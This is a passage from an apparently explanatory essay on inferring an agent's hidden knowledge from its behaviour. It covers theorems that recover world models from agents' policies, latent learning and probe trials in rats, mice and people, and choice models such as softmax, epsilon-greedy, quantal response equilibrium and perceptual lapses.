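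Most people mean much more by a model than a fixed response to each state. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* points out that the regulator may give the same response in every state. A thermostat that reliably heated a room to 350°F would also be a good regulator by this standard. Conant and Ashby accept that some optimal regulators are not models, though they consider these unnecessarily complex.

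Later authors have tried to repair the idea. johnswentworth (2023), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, argues that an information bottleneck can force a regulator to build a real model, for instance when it must compress its observations before it learns which task it faces. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove that an observer can interpret any good regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them from its sensory input. But these beliefs are attributed by the observer and may be trivial.

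*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) reaches a stronger conclusion by assuming more about the agent. The agent makes one decision, which does not affect the environment, and the best decision depends on how the environment's variables are distributed. An outsider can intervene on any of these variables, singly or in random mixtures, and tells the agent what has changed. In almost all such tasks, if the agent decides optimally after every intervention, an observer who knows its utility function can work out from its decisions the causal links and probabilities among all the variables that affect its utility. If the agent falls slightly short of optimal, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to the shortfall, and the observer may miss weak causal links.

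The proof uses interventions at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose a doctor gains 1 by treating a sick patient, loses 1 by treating a healthy one, and gets 0 otherwise. Without examining anyone, she should treat if more than half of her patients are sick. An imaginary experimenter infects a random fraction of them and tells her the fraction. If she starts treating when the fraction passes 0.375, the normal rate of sickness must be 20%, because 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5. If the experimenter also gives everyone a fever and the doctor's threshold stays the same, fever does not cause the sickness.

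Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. The environment has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and its transition probabilities do not change. The agent always sees the current state and follows a deterministic policy. Its goals are sequences of up to n subgoals, or choices between such sequences, and it achieves each one with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. Its policy then determines every transition probability P with an error of at most

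√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition that happens 20% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 and goals up to 101 steps deep would reveal the probability to within about 0.06.

The observer extracts these probabilities by offering the agent bets. Suppose one of the levers in the two-room example works only some of the time. The agent must pull it ten times, and its first action is a bet that the lever will work either at most r times or more than r times. If the lever works 70% of the time, the better bet is "more than 6" when r = 6, with a 65% chance of success, and "at most 7" when r = 7, with a 62% chance. An optimal agent therefore switches from "more than" to "at most" at r = 7, and the observer can infer that the lever's reliability is close to 70%.

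Richens, Abel and colleagues tested a version of this procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents managed longer goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that single-step goals are not enough, because an agent can be optimal for all of them while its policy reveals nothing definite about the transition probabilities.

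*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and cannot see the whole state, as long as δ is below one half. A less able agent could toss a coin at each bet and reveal nothing. In the partially observable proof, an agent can do as well as possible by choosing the right side of the bet and then moving at random. The theorem thus tests whether the agent can judge odds, which it can do without being good at reaching particular states.

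The results in *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) require good performance only on average. If one side of a bet wins 80% of the time and the other 20%, an agent that achieves at least 85% of the best possible success rate must choose the better side at least 80% of the time. Nayebi stresses that such results cannot show that an agent distinguishes situations that its tasks never test.

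Optimal behaviour for a single goal reveals much less. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) starts with an observer who considers all transition probabilities equally likely. If the observer then learns which deterministic policy is optimal for one non-constant reward function, they gain exactly n log₂ m bits of information about an environment with n states and m actions. For the two rooms with two actions each, this is 2 bits, enough to identify one of the four possible policies but far too little to specify how reliable each lever is.

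These results do not show how the agent represents its world. Richens, Abel and colleagues prove that the policy encodes a model, but they say explicitly that this does not show that the agent uses the model to plan. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about the form the information takes. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) notes that the earlier theorems recover a model by giving the agent different tasks and comparing the resulting policies. If the agent has to work out its situation from its history, the information must be in its memory, so that paper studies what the memory has to contain.

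The theorems show even less about where the information came from. Both papers by Richens and his co-authors conclude that capable agents must have *learned* a model, but their assumptions concern only how well the agent performs. An engineer who already knew the transition probabilities could calculate the best action for every goal and history and store the answers in a table. The table would satisfy the assumptions, and an observer could extract the same model from it, although it had never learned anything. Evolution could in principle produce a similar agent. The conclusion about learning also requires the premise that the agent started without the information, which an observer has to establish from the agent's history.

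### Learning that stops short of the optimum

Learning does not always lead to optimal behaviour. Suppose a lamp lights up at random, on the left 70% of the time and on the right 30%, and a participant earns a point for each correct guess. A participant who always guesses left will be correct 70% of the time. Many people guess left on about 70% of trials and right on about 30%, which psychologists call *probability matching*. They are correct only about 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

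Participants' guesses follow the lamp's frequencies, so they have clearly learned something about it. They may match the frequencies because they are looking for a pattern, which would be worthwhile if the sequence had one. David Shanks, Richard Tunney and John McCarthy found in 2002 that many participants moved to always choosing the likelier side when they had money at stake, good feedback and long practice.

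An animal born with a fixed preference for the left scores 70% without learning anything, and a person who matches scores 58%. If the experimenter swaps the two sides, the animal's score drops to 30%, while the person, after some practice, returns to 58%.

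## Testing whether an agent knows more than its behaviour shows

People who match probabilities may already know that always guessing the likelier side would score better. Feedback and long practice can bring out that strategy, but they can also teach people something new. To find out what an agent already knows, an observer needs a *probe test*, a change in conditions that brings out knowledge without adding to it. Turning off the Q-learning agent's exploration is an ideal probe because it changes one number and leaves the agent's stored values unchanged. With animals and people, experimenters have to change the rewards, the surroundings or the instructions, and any of these changes can alter behaviour for reasons unrelated to knowledge.

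### Rats that learned a maze before they had a reason to

Psychologists call learning that does not yet show in behaviour *latent learning*. Hugh Blodgett introduced the idea in 1929, with three groups of rats that ran once a day through a maze of six units. One group found food at the end from the first day. The other two ate later in their home cages until Blodgett began leaving food in the maze, on day 3 for one group and day 7 for the other. He measured errors by counting how often the rats entered blind alleys. In the two groups that started without food in the maze, errors hardly fell until the rats first found food there, then dropped sharply over the next few days.

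Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik repeated the experiment in 1930 in a 14-unit maze. One group of rats found food every day, one never did, and one found it only from day 11. Until then, the third group wandered much like the rats that never found food. A textbook figure, Macmillan's *Latent Learning*, shows that on day 12 the third group did as well as the group that had found food from the start.

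The run on day 11 could not show whether the rats had already learned the route, because they found the food only at the end. They first had a reason to avoid the blind alleys on day 12. They might have learned the route from a single meal, but the rats that found food from the first day had needed many runs to perform as well. The rats must therefore have done most of their learning during the ten runs without food.

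Food might also make a rat run more purposefully regardless of what it knows. Spence and Lippitt addressed this possibility using a Y-shaped maze with water at the end of the right arm and food at the end of the left. For seven days they ran rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty, making sure that each rat visited both arms equally often. They then made some of the rats hungry and the others thirsty. On the first test run, the hungry rats went left more often and the thirsty rats went right more often. Extra effort alone would not have sent the two groups in opposite directions.

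The experimenters returned the rats to a cage with other rats after every training run, which was a mild reward, so the experiment is not evidence of learning without any reward. But they did this whichever arm a rat had entered, so it could not have taught the rat where the food was.

### Mice that perform better without a reward

In the maze experiments, adding a reward revealed what the rats knew. Kuchibhotla, Hindmarsh Sten and colleagues (2019), in *Dissociating task acquisition from expression during learning reveals latent knowledge*, found that removing a reward can do the same. They used a *go/no-go task*, in which an animal should act on one signal and hold back on another. Thirsty mice, with their heads held still, could get water by licking a tube after a "target" tone (a *hit*), but got nothing for licking after a "foil" tone of a different pitch (a *false alarm*).

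On a typical day, each mouse had 200 to 300 ordinary trials with the tube in place, then 20 to 40 probe trials without it, then more ordinary trials. Without the tube the mice could get no water, but they still stuck out their tongues. These are the average rates for 14 mice between trials 1,500 and 2,000:

| | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trials | 95.8% | 81.6% |
| Probe trials | 92.8% | 18.7% |

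The mice performed like experts in the probe trials, even though their behaviour in ordinary trials on the same days suggested that they had learned to lick after any tone.

The improvement disappeared as soon as the tube came back. In neighbouring blocks, the false-alarm rate was 81.9% just before the probe, 15.5% during it and 77.7% just after. If the mice had learned to tell the tones apart during the probe, they would probably have kept some of the benefit.

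Kuchibhotla and colleagues followed seven mice throughout training. On average, the mice reached expert level after 4,728 trials when judged by their ordinary trials, and after 1,765 when judged by their probes. They also differed much less in the probes, where the number of trials needed to reach expert level ranged from 1,348 to 2,332, compared with 2,187 to 8,838 in ordinary trials. An observer who ranked the mice by their ordinary performance would mostly have been ranking them on something other than how fast they learned the tones.

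In the first 500 trials, the mice licked after 82% of targets and 78% of foils with the tube in place, and after 36% and 25% without it. Removing the tube made these beginners lick less, but it did not make them look like experts. The later probes therefore revealed something the mice had learned in the meantime.

The tube might still have tempted the mice to lick. In another version of the task, mice pressed a lever, and the tube appeared only briefly to deliver water after a correct press. Ordinary and probe trials therefore looked the same until a reward was due. The false-alarm rate still fell from 80.0% in ordinary trials to 37.5% in probe trials, while the hit rate fell from 95.3% to 86.5%. Rats and two ferrets, tested on different tasks, also did better in probe trials.

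The false alarms may have been exploration rather than a failure of control. Kuchibhotla and colleagues calculated that early in training, licking after both tones earned the most water. They also found that the mice responded faster when water was available, which could be a sign of impulsiveness. The difference matters for models of how knowledge becomes action, but either way, an observer who judged the mice by their false alarms would underestimate what they knew.

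### Separating acquisition from expression in the brain

Learning something and showing it may depend on different processes. In *Rapid emergence of latent knowledge in the sensory cortex drives learning*, Drieu, Zhu and colleagues tried to separate these processes by silencing the auditory cortex, a brain region that processes sound. They used mice in which blue light activates the neurons that inhibit this region. Control mice received the same light but lacked the protein that responds to it.

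A mouse that performs badly while its cortex is silenced may not have learned, or it may have learned but be unable to use what it knows. To tell these apart, Drieu and colleagues silenced the cortex on 90% of the ordinary trials and left it working on the other 10% and on all the probes. They used the probes to measure what the mice had learned about the tones (acquisition). They used the ordinary trials without silencing to measure how far the mice showed that learning when water was available (expression).

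The mice with a silenced auditory cortex did worse than the controls on both measures. They also did worse on expression when the researchers aligned the mice by the day each reached 65% accuracy in the probes, so slower acquisition did not explain the whole gap. Silencing the visual cortex instead did no harm. In four mice that had already mastered the task, silencing the auditory cortex made no difference. Mice whose auditory cortex was silenced during training learned more slowly, and the silencing gradually stopped harming their performance. The auditory cortex therefore seems to help mice learn the task, but they can perform the task without it once they have mastered it.

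Neural recordings from other mice gave more direct evidence of what they expected. A group of 155 neurons became active late in a trial if the mouse had licked after the target, even in probe trials, when no water came. The neurons did not become active when the mouse ignored the target, and licking alone did not activate them. This activity appeared within about 40 hits, and Drieu and colleagues interpret it as a prediction of reward.

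The researchers then looked for the same activity during false alarms. In one mouse, it accompanied 101 of 423 false alarms on ordinary trials. Across the mice, false alarms with this activity were most common early in training. Later, the mice usually licked after the foil without any sign of expecting water. This evidence is important because it comes from ordinary trials, so it does not depend on assuming that mice are in the same state with and without the tube.

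According to OneNeuro Initiative's *Brain imaging reveals surprises about learning* (2025), a Johns Hopkins University announcement of Drieu and colleagues' study in *Nature*, the mice learned in 20 to 40 tries and were experimenting when they made their later errors. The recordings support the early learning better than the experimenting, because a mouse that licks on impulse does not expect water either. Drieu and colleagues list impulsiveness and disengagement as possible causes of such errors.

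### A similar result in people, with a different explanation

Kurtenbach, Ort and colleagues (2022), in *Removal of reinforcement improves instrumental performance in humans*, gave 60 people a comparable task. Participants saw twelve unfamiliar figures, one at a time, and could press a button in response to each. Pressing earned them 2 cents for six of the figures and lost them 2 cents for the other six. Not pressing had no payoff and produced no feedback. Five blocks of 36 probe trials without any feedback interrupted the task, and the experimenters told participants to keep responding as before during these trials.

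Performance in such a task depends on how well someone tells the two kinds of figure apart and on how willing they are to press at all. Signal detection theory has a measure for each. If H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = ½ [ z(H) + z(F) ]

The function z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. *Sensitivity*, d′, is about 2 for someone with 84% hits and 16% false alarms, and 0 for someone who presses equally often for both kinds of figure. *Response bias*, c, is higher the more readily someone presses. (Many textbooks reverse its sign.)

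In the probes, d′ was 0.47 higher than in the 36 trials before them. Hits fell by 8 percentage points and false alarms by 15. Like the mice, the participants appeared to know more than their earlier responses had shown.

But the participants were still learning, so later trials would have been better than earlier ones anyway. When feedback returned, d′ fell by only 0.15. If learning added the same amount at each step, it would account for 0.16 of the original rise, and the removal of feedback for 0.31. Kurtenbach and colleagues therefore relied mainly on models that estimate what each participant had learned at every trial. In these models, the probability of pressing is

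P(press) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(Q + b)/τ))

Q is the learned value of pressing for the current figure, and b is a bias towards pressing regardless of the figure. The *temperature* τ determines how closely choices follow Q + b, and a higher temperature makes them more random. τ should fall if the probes helped participants use what they had learned, whereas b should fall if the probes only made them more cautious.

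The researchers compared four versions of the model with the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, so that lower scores are better:

| What could differ between ordinary and probe trials | Median score |
|---|---|
| Bias only | 557.9 |
| Nothing | 561.6 |
| Bias and temperature | 563.5 |
| Temperature only | 566.9 |

The version in which only the bias changed did best. When both parameters could change, the bias fell clearly but the temperature did not change significantly. Kurtenbach and colleagues concluded that the participants had become less inclined to press, and that the probes had uncovered no hidden knowledge.

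### How a change of bias can raise d′

It may seem odd that a change of bias could affect a measure designed to exclude bias. The explanation is that d′ assumes normally distributed noise, whereas the model above uses a logistic curve. Suppose that Q + b, divided by τ, gives a net drive to press of 3 for a rewarded figure and 1 for a penalised one. The person then becomes more cautious, and both drives fall by 2:

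| | Net drives | Hits | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3 and 1 | 95% | 73% | 1.05 |
| After | 1 and −1 | 73% | 27% | 1.23 |

The difference between the drives is 2 in both rows, so the person values the two kinds of figure as before. Yet d′ rises from 1.05 to 1.23. The hit rate starts near the top of the curve, where it is nearly flat, and the false-alarm rate starts on a steeper part, so the same change in drive lowers the hit rate by 22 percentage points and the false-alarm rate by 46.

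As the table shows, an equal fall in the drive to lick can produce quite unequal falls in hits and false alarms, which also weakens an argument in the mouse study. Kuchibhotla and colleagues reasoned that if the tube merely added to this drive, removing the tube should reduce both rates equally. In sessions where both rates were below 100%, false alarms fell by about 49 percentage points and hits by about 15.

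Kurtenbach and colleagues suggest that participants were initially biased towards pressing because it was the only way to find out what a figure was worth, which made it useful even when it lost money. Probes gave no feedback, so this reason for pressing disappeared. The researchers predict that removing feedback would not help in a task that showed people the outcomes of both options, and would harm performance in a task that favoured holding back.

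### Whether bias explains the mice

The published averages for the mice allow a rough test of the same explanation, though the calculation below does not come from either paper.

The *log-odds* of a rate p is ln(p / (1 − p)), which under logistic choice equals the net drive. For the 14 mice, it changes as follows:

| | Hits | False alarms | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trials | 3.13 | 1.49 | 1.64 |
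| Probe trials | 2.56 | −1.47 | 4.03 |

In this simple model, a constant shift in bias cannot produce the result alone, because it would lower both drives by the same amount and leave the gap between them at 1.64. A shift large enough to bring false alarms down to 18.7% would also have cut hits to about 54%, but the mice still licked after 92.8% of targets.

A change of temperature alone fails too, because it multiplies each drive by a positive number and so can't turn a positive drive negative. Kuchibhotla and colleagues make the same point when they note that a false-alarm rate above 50% would have to stay above 50%.

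Indiscriminate licking fits the data better. Suppose a mouse licks regardless of what it hears on some ordinary trials, and behaves as it does in a probe on the rest. To match the false-alarm rate of 81.6%, it would have to lick indiscriminately on about 77% of ordinary trials. It would then lick after 98% of targets, close to the mice's actual rate of 95.8%.

Bias can still explain the results with an extra assumption, because log-odds are very sensitive to a few misses when the hit rate is near 100%. If the mice fail to attend to 4% of tones of either kind, the log-odds gap on the remaining trials would be about 4.4 with the tube and 4.8 without it, which is nearly constant. This version uses four adjustable numbers to fit four rates, so its good fit is no evidence for it, but the averages don't rule it out.

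Under both explanations, the mice could already tell the tones apart well while they were licking after 80% of foils. If they licked indiscriminately, they were not using this knowledge on most trials. If they had a strong bias toward licking, the knowledge affected their licking all along, but they licked so often after both kinds of tone that the effect hardly showed.

Data from all of training are more informative than one set of averages. Kuchibhotla and colleagues fitted a model in which each tone both excites and inhibits licking. Shifting the threshold for licking, which amounts to a change of bias, fitted the learning curves better than changing the overall gain, but it could not match both ordinary and probe trials. Changing only the strength of inhibition fitted best.

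To see why, suppose both tones excite licking by 4, and the mouse has learned to inhibit licking by 1 after the target and by 5 after the foil. With inhibition at full strength, the net drives are 3 and −1, which give 95% hits and 27% false alarms. Halving the inhibition leaves the associations unchanged but shifts the drives to 3.5 and 1.5, which raises hits only to 97% but false alarms to 82%.

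The behaviour of some of the rats is also hard to explain by a general reluctance to act. In their task, a tone meant that food was coming unless a light had come on first. In the probes, the share of time that six rats spent at the food cup fell from 50% to 31% after the light and tone, but rose from 61% to 70% after the tone alone. The rise was not statistically significant, but reluctance to approach the cup should have produced a fall.

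The evidence from the mice that pressed a lever is less clear. Their log-odds gap grew only from 1.62 to 2.37, so a change in bias could explain much more of their improvement. Bias may matter more in some tasks than in others, and the human result does not show what happened in the mice.

### Instructions, second tasks and finer measures

Instructions can affect how much of their learning people show. In *Speed and accuracy instructions affect two aspects of skill learning differently*, Vékony, Pleche and colleagues (2022) asked people to press keys matching the positions of symbols on a screen. Some short sequences of positions were more common than others, so people who had learned this would respond faster to the likelier positions. The researchers told one group to be fast and the other to be accurate. During practice, this speed advantage was about 8% of the typical response time in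 the fast group and 4% in the accurate group.

When Vékony and colleagues then told both groups to value speed and accuracy equally, they found no significant difference in this kind of knowledge, although the earlier comparison might have suggested that the fast group had learned twice as much. This is only weak evidence that the groups had learned the same amount, since the data were about twice as likely if there was no difference as if there was one. But it is enough to make the earlier comparison unreliable as a measure of learning.

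A second task can also make learning hard to detect. In *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge Both Improve Dual Task Performance*, Ewolds, Bröker and colleagues (2017) had people follow a moving target with a joystick while pressing a pedal whenever they heard a high-pitched tone. The middle part of the target's path was the same on every practice trial, and the parts on either side varied. The researchers could not demonstrate any learning of the repeated part during practice, but in later tests the participants tracked it better than the other parts.

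The advantage appeared in the later tests both with and without the tones, so the experiment does not establish that the second task had been hiding the participants' knowledge. Ewolds and colleagues suggest that fatigue may have played a part during training, at least for participants who knew about the repetition. The experiment does show that a failure to find learning during practice can be misleading.

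An observer can sometimes find hidden knowledge by measuring something else under the same conditions. Moore and Kuchibhotla (2022), in *Slow or sudden*, report that mice start to hesitate before licking in response to the foil much earlier in training than they start to withhold licks. Counting licks misses this because late and quick licks are both false alarms.

They compare this with research on infants. Babies under about eight months tend not to reach for a hidden object, and Jean Piaget inferred that they do not know it still exists. Later researchers hid an object behind a screen, then lifted the screen to show that the object was gone. Five-month-old babies looked longer at this than at an unsurprising event. The babies had expected the object to be there, although they would not have reached for it.

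### Designing a probe test

An experimenter should change one condition at a time. Removing the lick tube took away both the water and an object the mice had learned to lick. The version with the lever separated these two changes and produced a smaller effect. The human probes removed the feedback, the winnings and a progress bar together, so we cannot tell from them which of these had encouraged people to press.

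The next step is to return to the original conditions, because animals and people change during a session even if nobody intervenes. Moore and Kuchibhotla point out that trained mice tend to make false alarms early in a session, when they are very thirsty, and to miss targets later, when they have drunk enough. If the experimenters had put all the probes at the end of the day, a fall in false alarms might have meant only that the mice were less thirsty. But they ran ordinary trials both before and after the probes, and the false alarms returned, so thirst is a poor explanation.

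When the behaviour does change, the experimenter should fit models in which bias, sensitivity or both can differ between conditions, and check whether each model reproduces the hit and false-alarm rates separately, not just a single score such as d′. Including a model with occasional inattention or indiscriminate responding also helps, since 4% of missed tones was enough to change the conclusion about the mice.

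The probe must also not teach the agent anything about the task. Withholding feedback helps, but an animal can still learn that its actions are no longer rewarded and stop responding, which is why Kuchibhotla and colleagues kept their probes short. If the probe involves a new reward, as in the maze experiments, the first response is the most informative, because the agent has not yet experienced the results of acting under the new conditions. Giving the same probe to a group without the earlier training shows how much of the performance is due to the probe alone.

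Even a careful probe can miss knowledge the agent has. In their first 500 trials, the mice licked after only 36% of targets when the tube was absent. They may not have learned yet that the tone meant water, or they may have learned it but seen no reason to lick without the tube. A probe in which the mice were more willing to respond could have distinguished these explanations.

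## Choosing a model of how knowledge becomes action

An observer who measures an agent's hidden knowledge has to decide whether its errors come from bias, inattention or random responding. An *execution model* states that decision as a formula that converts the agent's learned values into a probability for each action. Inferring values from actions requires such a model, and the choice of model can change the answer, as with the two agents beside the cliff.

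### Maximising, random exploration and softmax choice

The simplest execution model is exact maximising, in which the agent always takes the action with the highest value. It has no parameters to estimate and is a reasonable approximation when choices are easy and well practised. But it allows no errors, so it is as strict as Ng and Russell's condition.

Both agents beside the cliff followed the *epsilon-greedy* rule, which explores at random at a fixed rate. If there are n actions and the agent explores on a fraction ε of occasions, it takes the best action with probability 1 − ε + ε/n and each of the others with probability ε/n. This lets the agent keep discovering better actions, but it makes each error equally likely, however bad the consequences.

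Under softmax choice, the probability of action a is

P(a) = e^(Q(a)/τ) / Σ e^(Q(b)/τ)

where the sum runs over all the available actions b, and τ is the temperature. The odds of choosing a over b are e^((Q(a) − Q(b))/τ), so an agent rarely makes an expensive mistake but often makes a cheap one. One rationale is that agents misjudge values. If an agent adds a random error to the value of each action and takes whichever looks best, and the errors are independent draws from what statisticians call an extreme-value distribution, its choices follow this formula exactly. Many methods for inferring rewards from imperfect behaviour assume it.

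A well-known weakness of softmax choice is that the odds between two actions never depend on what else is available. Suppose a commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus the other half, and the bus company then paints half its buses blue. If she values each colour as much as she valued the red bus before, softmax choice implies that she will now take each of the three options a third of the time, so she drives less even though only the paint has changed. An observer can avoid this by merging equivalent actions before fitting the model, but that requires knowing which actions the agent regards as equivalent.

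### A preference that the wrong model hides

Suppose an agent values A above B and B above C. It explores 30% of the time by picking one of the three at random, and otherwise it picks A. It therefore picks A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each.

An observer who assumes softmax choice sees the agent pick A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each. The observer calculates that Q(A) − Q(B) = τ ln 8, or about 2.1τ, and concludes that B and C are worth the same. That conclusion is wrong, and further observations of the same choice will only make the observer more confident in it. The model's fit won't reveal the mistake, because softmax choice with freely adjustable values can reproduce these percentages exactly, along with any other set of probabilities above zero.

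The two models make different predictions if someone multiplies all the rewards by the same factor. Random exploration continues at the same rate. Under softmax choice with a fixed temperature, doubling the rewards squares the odds of 8 to 1, making them 64 to 1:

| Rewards | Random exploration (A, B, C) | Softmax choice (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| Halved | 80%, 10%, 10% | 58.6%, 20.7%, 20.7% |
| Original | 80%, 10%, 10% | 80%, 10%, 10% |
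| Doubled | 80%, 10%, 10% | 97.0%, 1.5%, 1.5% |

It doesn't take many observations to tell these two models apart. If the agent fails to choose A on four of 20 occasions when the rewards are doubled, that result is almost 90 times as likely under random exploration as under softmax choice.

Raising the stakes shows that the softmax model is wrong, but not whether the agent prefers B or C. To find that out, the observer can remove A. The agent will then pick B 85% of the time (70% deliberately, plus half of the 30% exploration), whereas an observer using the softmax model would expect an even split.

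Removing an option is also the safer test, because comparing stakes works only if the agent's exploration rate and temperature stay the same. An agent that explores less when more is at stake will look like a softmax chooser. A softmax chooser whose temperature rises in proportion to the rewards will have a constant error rate and look like a random explorer. But a softmax chooser that values B and C equally will choose them equally often at any temperature.

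### Errors in games

In a game, each player's best action depends on what the others do, including their mistakes. Game theorists usually start from the *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. Suppose two colleagues vote on a proposal that will pass only if both say yes, and each gains 1 if it passes. Both voting no is a Nash equilibrium because neither can change the result alone, although both would like the proposal to pass.

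In 1975, Reinhard Selten proposed ruling out such equilibria by imagining that each player's hand might tremble, so that players must give every action at least some small probability. If there is even a 1% chance that the other colleague will vote yes by accident, voting yes is strictly better than voting no. An equilibrium is *trembling-hand perfect* if the players' behaviour can approach it as the trembles shrink to zero. In this game, the only such equilibrium is for both players to vote yes. Selten did not require trembles to be rarer when they reduce the player's payoff more. Roger Myerson added that requirement in 1978, which makes the trembles more like softmax errors.

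Selten used trembles to choose between equilibria in which players make no mistakes. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) includes mistakes in the equilibrium itself. In the most common version of *quantal response equilibrium*, each player makes a softmax choice based on expected payoffs and correctly expects the others to do the same. The equilibrium is a set of probabilities that satisfies the softmax formula for every player at once. As the temperature falls to zero, it approaches a Nash equilibrium.

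For example, Ann and Bob each choose to show heads or tails on a coin. Ann wins 4 if both show heads and 1 if both show tails, and Bob wins 1 if the coins differ. In the Nash equilibrium, Ann shows heads half the time, because Bob could exploit any other frequency, and Bob shows heads 20% of the time. In the quantal response equilibrium with a temperature of 1, Ann shows heads about 72% of the time and Bob about 39%. Ann now shows heads more often because it offers her the larger prize, as one might expect.

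An observer who treated these frequencies as a Nash equilibrium would get both players' payoffs wrong. Ann's 72% would make Bob indifferent only if winning with heads were worth 2.6 times as much to him as winning with tails, but the two are worth the same. Bob's 39% would imply that Ann's prize for heads was about 1.6 times her prize for tails, when it was four times as large.

Quantal response equilibrium often fits experimental data much better than Nash equilibrium, but a good fit can mean little. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that in any finite game with simultaneous choices, a quantal response equilibrium can match any behaviour that gives every action some probability if the observer places no restrictions on the errors. The same is true if the observer requires only that the errors average zero and either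 have the same distribution for every action or are independent of one another.

Their construction for errors with the same distribution can be illustrated with one player who has two actions, the second of which pays 1 more than the first. The second action's error is equally likely to fall anywhere from −10 to 10. The first action's error is that number plus 2, minus 20 if the sum is above 10. Both errors are then spread evenly from −10 to 10 and average zero. But 90% of the time, the first action's error is higher by 2, which outweighs the difference in pay, so the player picks the worse action. Widening or narrowing the range can produce any other percentage.

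The theorem covers a single agent choosing alone, and it also applies to inferring payoffs from behaviour. If known payoffs place no limit on behaviour, we can't learn anything about unknown payoffs from behaviour in one situation.

The theorem does not apply to softmax choice, because softmax errors are independent and identically distributed, so agents must choose better actions more often. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, responded to an earlier draft of the proof by restricting the choice probabilities directly. They required players to choose actions with higher expected payoffs more often, and to choose an action more often if its expected payoff rises while the others stay the same. Haile and colleagues prefer to compare behaviour across several games, assuming that the distribution of errors is the same in all of them. Melo, Pogorelskiy and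 Shum (2019), in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, later developed a test that works without specifying the shape of that distribution.

The assumption that errors stay the same may be wrong. Haile and colleagues note that researchers usually estimate a new temperature for each version of an experiment. They also cite Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin Kuan Chong, who found that one distribution of errors predicted behaviour poorly across different games, and suggested that the errors change with the size of the payoffs. So an error rate that stays constant as stakes rise is weaker evidence of random exploration in people than the table of predictions above implies.

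### Errors that survive easy tasks

Softmax choice and its relatives usually describe how agents choose between values they already know. In perception experiments, an animal also has to work out which situation it is in, and should make fewer mistakes as the evidence gets clearer. Many animals still make mistakes when the evidence is overwhelming. Psychologists call these errors *lapses*, and include them in the formula for choosing, say, the right-hand option:

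P(right | x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) F(x)

F(x) rises from 0 to 1 as the evidence x for "right" grows stronger. The lapse rate γ is the chance of going right when the evidence clearly favours left, and λ is the chance of going left when it clearly favours right. The traditional explanation for lapses is that on some trials the animal's attention wanders and it ignores the evidence, or it makes a slip as it responds.

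Leaving lapses out of the model can distort an observer's other estimates. In *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration*, Pisupati, Chartarifsky-Lynn and colleagues (2021) trained rats to judge whether a series of clicks, flashes or both came faster or slower than 12.5 a second. A model without lapses, fitted to the rats' choices, made them appear to combine sight and sound better than is mathematically possible. This effect disappeared only when the model allowed a different lapse rate for each kind of trial. Averaged over 17 rats, the total lapse rate was 0.21 for clicks, 0.17 for flashes and 0.06 for both together.

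These differences are hard to explain as slips of movement, which should be equally common whatever the rat has heard or seen. Inattention could explain them if two signals attract more attention than one. To test this, Pisupati and colleagues mixed in trials that paired informative clicks with flashes at 12 a second, too close to the boundary to help much. A rat had to attend to these trials to recognise them, yet the lapse rate was higher on these trials than when the flashes and clicks agreed.

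Pisupati and colleagues argue that the rats were exploring. In their model, a rat chooses between actions by softmax, with a temperature that rises when the rat is less certain what each action is worth. The rat can lapse even when it knows that the series was fast, because the two responses differ in value by at most the reward for the correct one.

The researchers tested this by changing the reward on one side. They raised the reward for correctly reporting a fast series from the usual 24 microlitres of water to 36 for three rats, and cut it to 16 for three others. Lapses after fast series fell with the larger reward and rose with the smaller one, while lapses after slow series did not change. If lapses were guesses by an inattentive rat, they should have changed after both kinds of series, since a rat that has missed the signal can't tell which reward is available. If they were slips or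 exploration at a fixed rate, they should not have changed after either.

To see how large such an effect might be, suppose a softmax chooser lapses after 10% of fast series when the reward is 24 microlitres. At the same temperature, it would lapse after 3.6% at 36 microlitres and 19% at 16 microlitres.

A general preference for the better-rewarded side is a less plausible explanation, because the rats made almost no errors on occasional trials in which a light showed them where to go. Changing the rewards made no difference on these trials. Each group had only three rats, but the researchers found a similar one-sided effect in five others when they sometimes rewarded the wrong response to a fast series.

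Evidence from monkeys also supports exploration as an explanation for lapses. *Tonic exploration governs both flexibility and lapses* reports that two monkeys lapsed more in sessions where the outcome of one trial had more influence on the next choice (r = 0.49 over 89 sessions). Fatigue or boredom should instead have produced more lapses when the monkeys were learning less.

### Lapses that come in runs

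The lapse formula doesn't specify when lapses occur, and observers usually assume that trials are independent. Ashwood, Roy and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption in *Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making*, using 37 mice that turned a wheel to show which side of a screen a striped pattern was on. They fitted a hidden Markov model, in which an animal is in one of several states that an observer cannot see and has a fixed chance of changing state after each trial. Each state has its own formula for how the pattern and the mouse's recent history affect its choice.

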